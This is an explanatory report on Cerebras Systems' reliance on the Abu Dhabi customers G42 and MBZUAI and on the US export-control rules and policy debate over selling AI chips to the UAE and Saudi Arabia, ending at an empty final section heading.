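# Cerebras Systems and the US debate over selling AI chips to the Gulf

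## Cerebras, its customers in Abu Dhabi and why it needs export licenses

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Its 2025 revenue was $510.0 million, a small fraction of the revenue of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Two customers in Abu Dhabi supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue that year, according to figures in *Risk Factors*, a chapter of the registration statement that Cerebras filed in April 2026 before selling shares to the public. They are G42, an AI company with state-linked owners, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

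That dependence has made Cerebras, a mid-sized company, a test case in the wider debate over whether the United States should let advanced AI computing power go to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Opponents fear that China will get the chips or the use of them, and they point to G42's past ties to China. Supporters expect the Gulf states to buy from someone anyway and would rather the seller be American. Nvidia also sells to the Gulf, but it would still have many other markets if Washington refused to allow the sales. Without its Emirati customers, Cerebras would have had about $71 million in revenue in 2025.

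### The chip and the customers

Chipmakers usually cut a silicon wafer, a disc about the size of a dinner plate, into many separate chips. Cerebras makes a single chip out of the whole wafer. Its current processor, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimeters and has 4 trillion transistors. In its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) compares this with Nvidia's B200, which has 208 billion transistors on roughly 1,600 square millimeters. The large size is meant to increase speed, because AI work constantly moves data between processor cores and memory, and data moves far faster within one piece of silicon than between chips. Cerebras says its systems are up to 15 times as fast as leading Nvidia-style systems on many inference tasks, which involve running a finished model to answer requests.

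Customers can buy a CS-3, the computer system that Cerebras builds around one WSE-3, for their own data center, or rent time on machines that Cerebras operates. The company sold mainly hardware until August 2024, when it opened its inference cloud. The choice matters for export law because a CS-3 delivered to Abu Dhabi crosses a border, whereas a customer there can use one in California over a network without the machine leaving the country.

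Cerebras has depended on Abu Dhabi for about as long as it has been growing. Its revenue rose from $78.7 million in 2023 to $136.4 million in the first half of 2024 alone, according to Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. G42 accounted for $119.1 million of that half-year's total, or 87%, and for 97% of hardware revenue, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. In a draft registration statement of August 2024, Cerebras (2024) acknowledged that "one primary customer" supported a substantial portion of its business and promised to diversify.

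G42's share of Cerebras's revenue dropped from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but most of the revenue had moved to another Abu Dhabi institution, MBZUAI, which accounted for 62% in 2025. Cerebras notes in *Risk Factors* that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties with respect to each other, an accounting term for organizations connected by common control or significant influence.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI |
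|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | – |
| Full year 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | – |
| Full year 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% |

The two quarterly rows rest on an inference, because their source, Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), identifies the largest customers only as A and B, which are related to each other. Customer A owed 78% of the company's receivables at the end of 2025, and MBZUAI owed 77.9% on the same date, so A is MBZUAI and B is almost certainly G42. If so, the combined Emirati share fell from 88% to 74% in a year because Cerebras gained other customers, even though Emirati purchases rose from about $88 million to about $143 million.

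The most important new customer is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In December 2025 it committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity (the industry measures data centers by the power they draw) in a deal Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. OpenAI can add another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. It also lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion to build the capacity and received a warrant to buy Cerebras shares. In March 2026 Cerebras signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which will be the first of the giant cloud companies to put Cerebras machines in its own data centers.

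At the end of March 2026, Cerebras had $25.0 billion of contracted work still to deliver, much of it for OpenAI. That was about 49 times its 2025 revenue, but Cerebras expects to record only 16% of the total as revenue by March 2028. OpenAI brought in only $16.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 9% of sales, and it can cancel part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses its delivery dates. Cerebras could plausibly reduce its reliance on customers in Abu Dhabi, but to do so it would have to build data centers very fast.

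Cerebras's revenue may be shifting from hardware to cloud services. In August Cerebras (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $126.0 million from cloud and other services, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, and $54.1 million from hardware, half the first-quarter figure. Hardware sales, which export licenses affect most directly, fell from 57% of revenue to 30% between the two quarters. One quarter is weak evidence, though. Cerebras calls hardware revenue "lumpier" than cloud revenue, and a single large shipment could reverse the proportion.

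### How export control reaches a wafer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, which the regulations define by technical characteristics, and the destination, which BIS has sorted into Country Groups according to how strictly it controls exports there. An export license allows the exporter to ship a controlled item to a named foreign recipient. BIS grants these licenses case by case, often with conditions.

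BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to three Country Groups: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (countries of concern over missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The UAE and Saudi Arabia came under the controls because they were then in D:4. BIS also required a license for sales to any company headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the control by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

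The rules have moved since then, through the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS later declined to enforce, and a July 2026 rule that lets named recipients in the UAE receive AI chips without a license. The October 2023 controls are nonetheless the ones under which Cerebras sought its licenses, and they depend on a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP):

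TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is handling. If a chip's maker advertises its speed in single operations, TPP is that speed, in trillions per second, times the bit length. The main threshold in the October 2023 controls is 4,800, but a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also be covered if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the main threshold.

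For the CS-3, Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS, or 125,000 trillion operations a second. At 16 bits that gives

125,000 × 16 = 2,000,000

which is some 125 times the H100's figure. It is best read as an upper bound. Many of the numbers inside an AI model are zeros, and a chip that can skip multiplications by zero may advertise a speed that includes the skipped ones. Exporters have to calculate TPP for dense operations, with nothing skipped. Cerebras describes the WSE-3's 900,000 cores as "optimized for sparse linear algebra", which is exactly this kind of skipping, so the advertised speed may well include it.

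The uncertainty hardly matters for licensing. Even if skipping accounts for nine-tenths of the advertised speed, the TPP would be 200,000, about forty times the threshold and equal to that of a dozen H100s. Nvidia has at times designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to fit under US limits. Cerebras never cuts the wafer apart, so each wafer counts as a single chip, and even on this cautious assumption the company would have to give up some 97% of its product's performance to do the same. It needs either a license or a rule that exempts the buyer.

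The chip's size also means that an export cap on Cerebras's products isn't much use unless it is set in units of total processing performance (TPP). A cap on the number of chips would count one CS-3 the same as one H100.

### Where the machines went

For several years G42 paid for computers that stayed in the United States. In July 2023 Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of AI supercomputers that Cerebras would build and G42 would fund. The first two went up in Santa Clara and Stockton, California, and the third, with 64 CS-3 systems, in Dallas. G42 could use them remotely from Abu Dhabi, and since no hardware left the country, Cerebras needed no export license to install them. Reuters reported in October 2025 that G42's Cerebras machines had remained in the United States. The export rules probably encouraged this arrangement, but they cannot fully explain it, because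 the companies chose California three months before BIS extended its controls to the Gulf.

Regulators built export controls around shipments, which left a gap for remote access that Washington has considered closing. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and requiring some providers to report any foreign customer who trains a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act. Cerebras lists both in *Risk Factors* as possible constraints on its business. If either took effect, keeping the machines in Texas or California would no longer put G42's use of them beyond the reach of export regulators.

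In the 2024 version of *Risk Factors*, Cerebras warned investors that it could not guarantee getting every export license it needed. Constellation Research noted that the company had a license at that point for the CS-2, the predecessor of the CS-3. By April 2026, BIS had licensed Cerebras to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE, although Cerebras was still describing the CS-4 as a future product.

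The licenses require both Cerebras and the customer to meet what the company calls "rigorous security and compliance obligations", meant to prevent abuse of the technology and diversion of hardware from its approved recipient to a forbidden one. Cerebras describes these obligations only in general terms, so an outsider cannot judge how strict they are. If either side breaks the conditions, BIS may revoke the license, even after Cerebras has built the machines, and the company could face fines, criminal sanctions or the loss of its right to export at all. A lapse by a customer in Abu Dhabi could therefore damage Cerebras's sales everywhere outside the United States.

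An export license does not prove that a shipment took place. The best public clue to whether Cerebras systems are now in the UAE is indirect and comes from where the company bills its customers. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras billed $24.6 million to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, close to the roughly $24 million implied by MBZUAI's share of revenue. G42 accounted for about $64 million in the same quarter, so Cerebras must have billed most of that inside the United States, which is consistent with the machines staying there. A year later, billings to Europe, the Middle East and Africa had risen to $123.2 million, again almost exactly MBZUAI's share. Cerebras also sold $110.6 million of hardware that quarter, so much of what MBZUAI bought was probably machines.

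This pattern is consistent with Cerebras having begun to deliver systems to Abu Dhabi, but also with MBZUAI having bought machines and left them in an American data center, because Cerebras sorts revenue by the customer's billing address, not by where the equipment is. The figures show only that most of the revenue now comes from customers billed abroad.

Cerebras appears to have little presence in Saudi Arabia, where it is at most a prospective seller. It reportedly reached an agreement in 2024 with Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the Saudi state oil company, but it names no Saudi buyer among its significant customers in its 2026 filings, and the export licenses it describes there are for the UAE.

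### The separate review of G42's investment

G42 was also an investor in Cerebras. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign stakes in American companies, but its approval of an investment does not authorize chip exports. Cerebras and G42 notified the committee of G42's plan to buy shares, then changed the plan so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. They also asked to withdraw the notice, according to the commentary site TensorFeed, which says that non-voting shares "do not change the commercial dependence". The review delayed the stock-market listing Cerebras had sought in 2024. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025, and by that December G42 was not on the company's list of investors, according to press reports. Cerebras completed its listing on the Nasdaq exchange on May 15, 2026, selling 34.5 million shares at $185 each and raising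 about $6.2 billion after costs.

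## US rules and deals on AI chips for the Gulf since January 2025

At the start of 2025, Cerebras needed a BIS license to sell to Abu Dhabi. BIS had published no limit on the total computing power it would license for the UAE or Saudi Arabia until the Biden administration set one in its last days.

### A ceiling for each country

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, on January 13, 2025. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, but exempted buyers in favored countries. *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the resulting system as a set of tiers based on perceived risk. The top tier, which could buy almost freely, was the United States and 18 allies, including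 Japan and Britain. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS would by default refuse licenses for sales to them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier with most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland.

For a middle-tier country, BIS would normally approve licenses until the country had received 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, the computing power of about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse. If the CS-3 has a TPP of 2,000,000, the upper bound that follows from its advertised speed, the number of systems that would have used up the whole allowance is

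790,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 395

That is about six times the size of the 64-system supercomputer that Cerebras and G42 planned for Dallas. On the cautious estimate of 200,000 TPP per system, the figure rises to 3,950 systems. Cerebras could not have counted on the whole amount in either case, because the ceiling covered every seller and Nvidia's customers in the UAE would have used part of it.

Chips could be sold outside the country ceiling in two ways. Exporters could fill small orders without a license, up to a yearly limit for each recipient. Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, which were data-center operators vetted in advance by BIS and required to meet security standards. A "universal" validated end user had to be based in a top-tier country. It could build in many places, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than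 7% in any one middle-tier country. A "national" validated end user could be based in a middle-tier country and received a separate allowance for each country where it was approved.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s | In CS-3s, at 2,000,000 TPP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million TPP | about 1,700 | 13 |
| Ordinary licenses, whole country through 2027 | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | 395 |
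| National validated end user, per company and country through 2027 | about 5.1 billion TPP | about 320,000 | about 2,500 |

Winning national status would therefore have mattered far more to G42 than the UAE's ceiling. Cerebras could have sought universal status for its own cloud, but the 7% limit would have kept an Emirati branch small. An operator with 100 CS-3s in total could have placed at most seven in Abu Dhabi.

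The rule also affected G42's use of machines in California, because it imposed the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which the developer keeps private). G42 could still have trained such a model in the United States, but it would have needed a license to transfer the weights to the UAE.

The rule's requirements never bound an exporter in practice. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

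### Eighteen months without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffery Kessler, who led BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The bureau said it would issue a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

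The diffusion rule was not repealed, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process. GAO accepted this account of the repeal, but it considered the order telling staff not to enforce the rule a final policy. In May 2026, GAO concluded that this policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. BIS did not change its approach after the decision. It had sent a draft final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News.

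Companies selling to Poland or Switzerland would need a license only if BIS decided to enforce the diffusion rule after all, so the legal uncertainty mattered more to them than to Cerebras. For Cerebras, the announcement removed the cap on chip exports but not the need for a license, because both Gulf states were still in Country Group D:4, where BIS continued to enforce the October 2023 license requirement.

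BIS also kept its 2023 license requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as it confirmed on May 31 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement therefore applied to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai even if the UAE's own status changed.

### The May 2025 agreements and the wait for licenses

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS made its announcement, at the start of a Gulf tour that produced technology agreements with both governments. The US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than six times the capacity OpenAI has ordered from Cerebras. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, on the campus with OpenAI as a partner. The first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, from October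 of that year.

The chip volumes never appeared in a published rule. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. At that rate, the UAE would have received ten times as many chips each year as the diffusion rule allowed over three years, and the chips would have been faster.

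In Saudi Arabia the buyer was Humain, a state-backed AI company that the kingdom launched the same week. Nvidia agreed to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a $10 billion joint project with Humain. Cerebras was not among the announced partners in Stargate UAE or among Humain's first suppliers.

These agreements were political commitments, and exporters still needed licenses from BIS, which came slowly. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars of Nvidia exports to the UAE, all for American companies' projects and none for G42, after the Emiratis firmed up plans for matching investment in the United States. In November Microsoft said it had received licenses in September for its own data centers in the UAE.

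G42 had to wait until November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The purchases were subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS would monitor. Commerce did not publish the requirements. G42's limit was about a third of the yearly volume that Reuters had reported for the company in May.

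It was still a great deal of computing power. Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers for the processor in a GB300, which gives a TPP of around 60,000. Counting one processor per GB300, each company's approval comes to

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

or more than two and a half times what the diffusion rule would have allowed under ordinary licenses for the whole UAE through 2027. The same amount of TPP would cover about 1,050 CS-3s. Commerce defined the quantity in Nvidia equivalents without saying whether other makers' chips counted toward it, so it is unclear how Cerebras's own licenses relate to the total.

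Some of the hardware has since arrived in Saudi Arabia, where Humain was serving customers from AMD systems by about the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from export-control groups D:3 (chemical and biological concern) and D:4 (missile concern) and added it to A:5, the list of close partners (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). BIS cited military cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own system of trade controls. Reuters' report that day, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), also linked the decision to the UAE's growing part in Washington's strategy toward Iran.

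The move would by itself have freed chip exports to almost any buyer in the UAE, because BIS was enforcing the license requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and was excusing those in A:5. BIS chose not to go that far. It wrote in a separate provision that keeps the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, and then exempted three sets of recipients through a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR:

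- agencies of the UAE government, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces;
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42, its cloud and infrastructure unit;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

A shipment qualifies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users have this approval. The purchaser and any middleman do not need it. A company can apply to BIS to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

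G42 and Core42 have a more limited approval than the American companies. It covers AI chips but not the other sensitive goods that the American companies may also receive without a license, and it expires on April 6, 2027. BIS explained that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. But under the note in the list, the approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention conversion to U.S. companies, so BIS would seem to need to take further action even if the two convert.

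BIS also did not define a US company for this purpose. Reincorporating in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require an American headquarters or American owners. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). That would bring in American owners, but control would stay in Abu Dhabi if G42 sold only a minority stake.

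MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that focuses on AI, is not on the list, but BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. Exporters must still apply for those licenses.

### What the July rule changes for Cerebras

BIS did not mention Cerebras in the rule. The table applies the rule's text to the company's actual and possible customers, and "apparently" marks places where BIS could interpret the text differently.

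| Recipient of a CS-3 | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G42 or Core42 in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 | On the approved-entity list |
| MBZUAI | Apparently yes | Not listed, and probably not a government agency |
| Amazon or OpenAI in the UAE | No | On the approved-entity list |
| A data center that Cerebras runs for itself in the UAE | Apparently yes | Cerebras is not listed |
| MGX | Yes | Not listed, though BIS promises a favorable review |
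| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The rule covers only the UAE |

The exemption helps Cerebras sell to G42, which accounts for a shrinking share of its revenue, but apparently not to MBZUAI, now its largest customer. The university could argue that it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, but BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government agencies' contractors and grantees from the government exemption. A state-funded university looks more like a grantee than an agency. Cerebras can keep selling to MBZUAI under export licenses it already holds.

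G42 might take delivery of machines that MBZUAI pays for, since the purchaser need not be on the list. But all end users must have approval, and the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A researcher at MBZUAI who logs in to a machine in G42's data center uses it without receiving it, and so is arguably not an end user. Cerebras would take a considerable legal risk if it relied on that argument without asking BIS first.

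The listing of American companies may help Cerebras more than the listing of G42. OpenAI and Amazon, its two big new partners, could each install CS-3s in their own Emirati data centers without a license, and their exemption has no expiry date. But if Cerebras operated the data center and rented the capacity to OpenAI, Cerebras would be receiving the machines and would apparently need a license or its own place on the list. The company's shift from selling hardware to running a cloud therefore makes the exemption less useful to it, at least in the UAE.

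### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations on November 19, 2026, through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It changes little for Saudi Arabia. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores the earlier license requirement for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so exporters to Humain still have to apply for licenses.

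The larger change is a license requirement based on who uses the chips after delivery. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into an overseas data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later and the chips change use. Operators already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

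For Nvidia's H100 the threshold is about 750 chips. For Cerebras it could be as few as

12,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 6 systems

or 60 on the cautious estimate of the CS-3's TPP. A single modest Cerebras cluster in Abu Dhabi could exceed it if the users were Chinese companies.

G42's place on the approved-entity list does not appear to exempt it from the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS stated in July that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744, which includes that section. Before shipping to G42 without a license, Cerebras would therefore have to find out who G42's cloud customers are and who owns them. That could become harder if G42 sells cloud services abroad, because there would be more foreign customers to check. In October G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, EconoTimes reported.

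BIS aimed the November control at data centers outside the United States and at companies from China and the other embargoed countries, so it does not cover G42's use of Cerebras machines in California or Texas.

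## The case for restricting sales to the Gulf

Much of the American case for restricting AI chip sales to the Gulf began with objections to one buyer, G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. Critics now include Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and analysts at several research groups. Some of their objections don't depend on G42's dealings with China.

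### G42 and China

G42 built its early business partly on Chinese technology. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, provided G42's infrastructure, according to a New York Times investigation that Fortune (2023) summarized. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier links to China. His earlier company, Pegasus, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business.

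Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42's Chinese partners with his UAE counterpart, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42. American officials feared that the company could pass advanced US technology to Chinese firms or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42*. Gallagher's accusations were broader. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he cited documents the committee had reviewed and wrote that Xiao ran or had ties to a large network of companies in the UAE and China that supported the Chinese military. G42 categorically denied the allegations, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

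G42 had by then announced a break with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023, and the company said it would use American hardware instead, according to Fortune (2023). By February 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher said he was "glad to see" the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Microsoft invested in G42 that April, and the US government required the removal of Chinese hardware as a condition of the deal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the investment a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported.

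The best reply to worries about G42's past is that American pressure worked. Critics can accept this and still object to the July 2026 rule, because Washington could withhold the chips when it applied that pressure.

It is hard to judge how complete G42's break with China was. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, cites this as a sign that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. The transfer may have been ordinary, but it moved the Chinese holdings to another Emirati owner.

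The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology, including software to optimize missile flight, that China used to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes G42's involvement as unconfirmed. Even if the report is accurate, the transfer came before G42's promises of 2023 and 2024, so it does not show that the company broke them.

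None of these accounts describes an American AI chip going from G42 to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But the case against G42 is based on its earlier conduct and on what other companies have done elsewhere.

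The shortage of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because evidence is found only if someone looks for it. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described the agency responsible for enforcing the security rules as "understaffed, underfunded, and poorly equipped". With Cerebras, the greater worry is who uses the machines, since a CS-3 is probably harder to smuggle than a batch of H100s. Each machine is large, a customer owns relatively few, and a thief would struggle to run one without Cerebras's software.

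### Chips that China can rent

A Chinese company can train a model without possessing any chips by renting time on them at a data center abroad. The United States had limited this in the UAE through conditions in export licenses. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an essay on the July rule, warned that those limits disappear where exporters no longer need licenses. Cerebras's licensed shipments to MBZUAI still carry security obligations, but it can now ship to G42, the company that worried Gallagher and Sullivan, without a license that would impose them.

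BIS's November rule on remote access addresses part of this problem and appears to apply to G42 despite the company's exemption. But the rule depends on the exporter knowing who the users are, and CFR says there is "ample evidence" of Chinese firms using shell companies to reach advanced chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. A customer could also avoid the rule by staying below its threshold of 12 million TPP per data center at each of several unconnected sites.

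Shipment controls would not stop G42 from letting another company use some of its computing capacity inside the United States. BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports as of January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The November rule works around this by attaching its condition to chips bound for foreign data centers, so it does not cover the machines that G42 funded in California and Texas.

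G42's computers in California remain within reach of American courts and inspectors, and their operator can disconnect a customer. That is a good argument for keeping them there rather than in Abu Dhabi, but it is still necessary to find out who is using them.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to require licenses for the remote use of controlled items and to penalize violations, but BIS would still have to decide which uses to restrict. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action when the law firm Latham & Watkins analyzed it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the bill becomes law, Cerebras could need a license to let G42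 log in to a machine in Texas.

BIS proposed a customer-identity rule for cloud providers in January 2024, and Cerebras still listed it as a proposal in April 2026. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who now chairs the House committee on China, introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, to stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words. The bill would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would probably achieve little without identity checks, because a provider that does not know its customer has few grounds for suspicion.

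### Leverage and the location of data centers

Another argument for restricting sales is that Washington can ask for something in return for access, because American companies design the most advanced AI chips. This argument would hold even if no Chinese company ever used a chip in the Gulf. According to an article in Just Security, control over computing power may prove to be among the country's "most valuable geopolitical assets", and the July rule gave much of it away in exchange for little. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will seek the same treatment, which would be harder to refuse after the UAE received it.

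G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts, which leaves the US government something to bargain with, so critics overstate how much Washington gave up when they describe the company's access as "near-unfettered". Their stronger point is that the Emirati investment and military cooperation BIS cited as reasons for the upgrade do not show Washington who is using a data center in Abu Dhabi.

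The Gulf states could also gain leverage over the United States, which is short of electricity for data centers while the Gulf has plenty. Eitel warned in CEPA's journal that if American companies came to rely on Gulf power to train their models, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would gain "immense long-term leverage". Senate Democrats said in 2025 that the Gulf deals would also take scarce chips from American developers. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", and that the Emiratis would fund at least as much AI infrastructure in the United States. American ownership would make it easier to screen customers, but the buildings and their power supply would still be in the UAE.

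Data centers abroad may also hold model weights, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Just Security's writers argue that protecting weights in the Gulf may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. This concern applies to Cerebras's business of running trained models, since a machine needs the weights to answer requests. The risk depends heavily on which models a customer runs, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing weights that the developer has already published.

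The war with Iran has made it riskier to put chips in the Gulf. Iran retaliated for US and Israeli strikes in 2026 by attacking the Gulf states, and data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets, according to a July essay in Just Security. When the essay appeared, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and missiles had just hit the company's Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

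Two of the essay's writers have modeled how the war affects data-center economics. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The model adds a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance equal to 0.5% of the investment. Under these assumptions, connection in the UAE takes 28 months, and returns there are likely to fall below those in the United States. A lasting peace would change these estimates, and satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus has continued.

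Such attacks would harm the United States more if they hit Cerebras machines in the UAE that OpenAI or Amazon used to serve American customers. If a missile destroyed machines that MBZUAI had bought, the university would bear most of the loss. BIS cited Emirati help against Iran as a reason to ease exports, but the war is also a reason to put fewer important computers in the UAE.

### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

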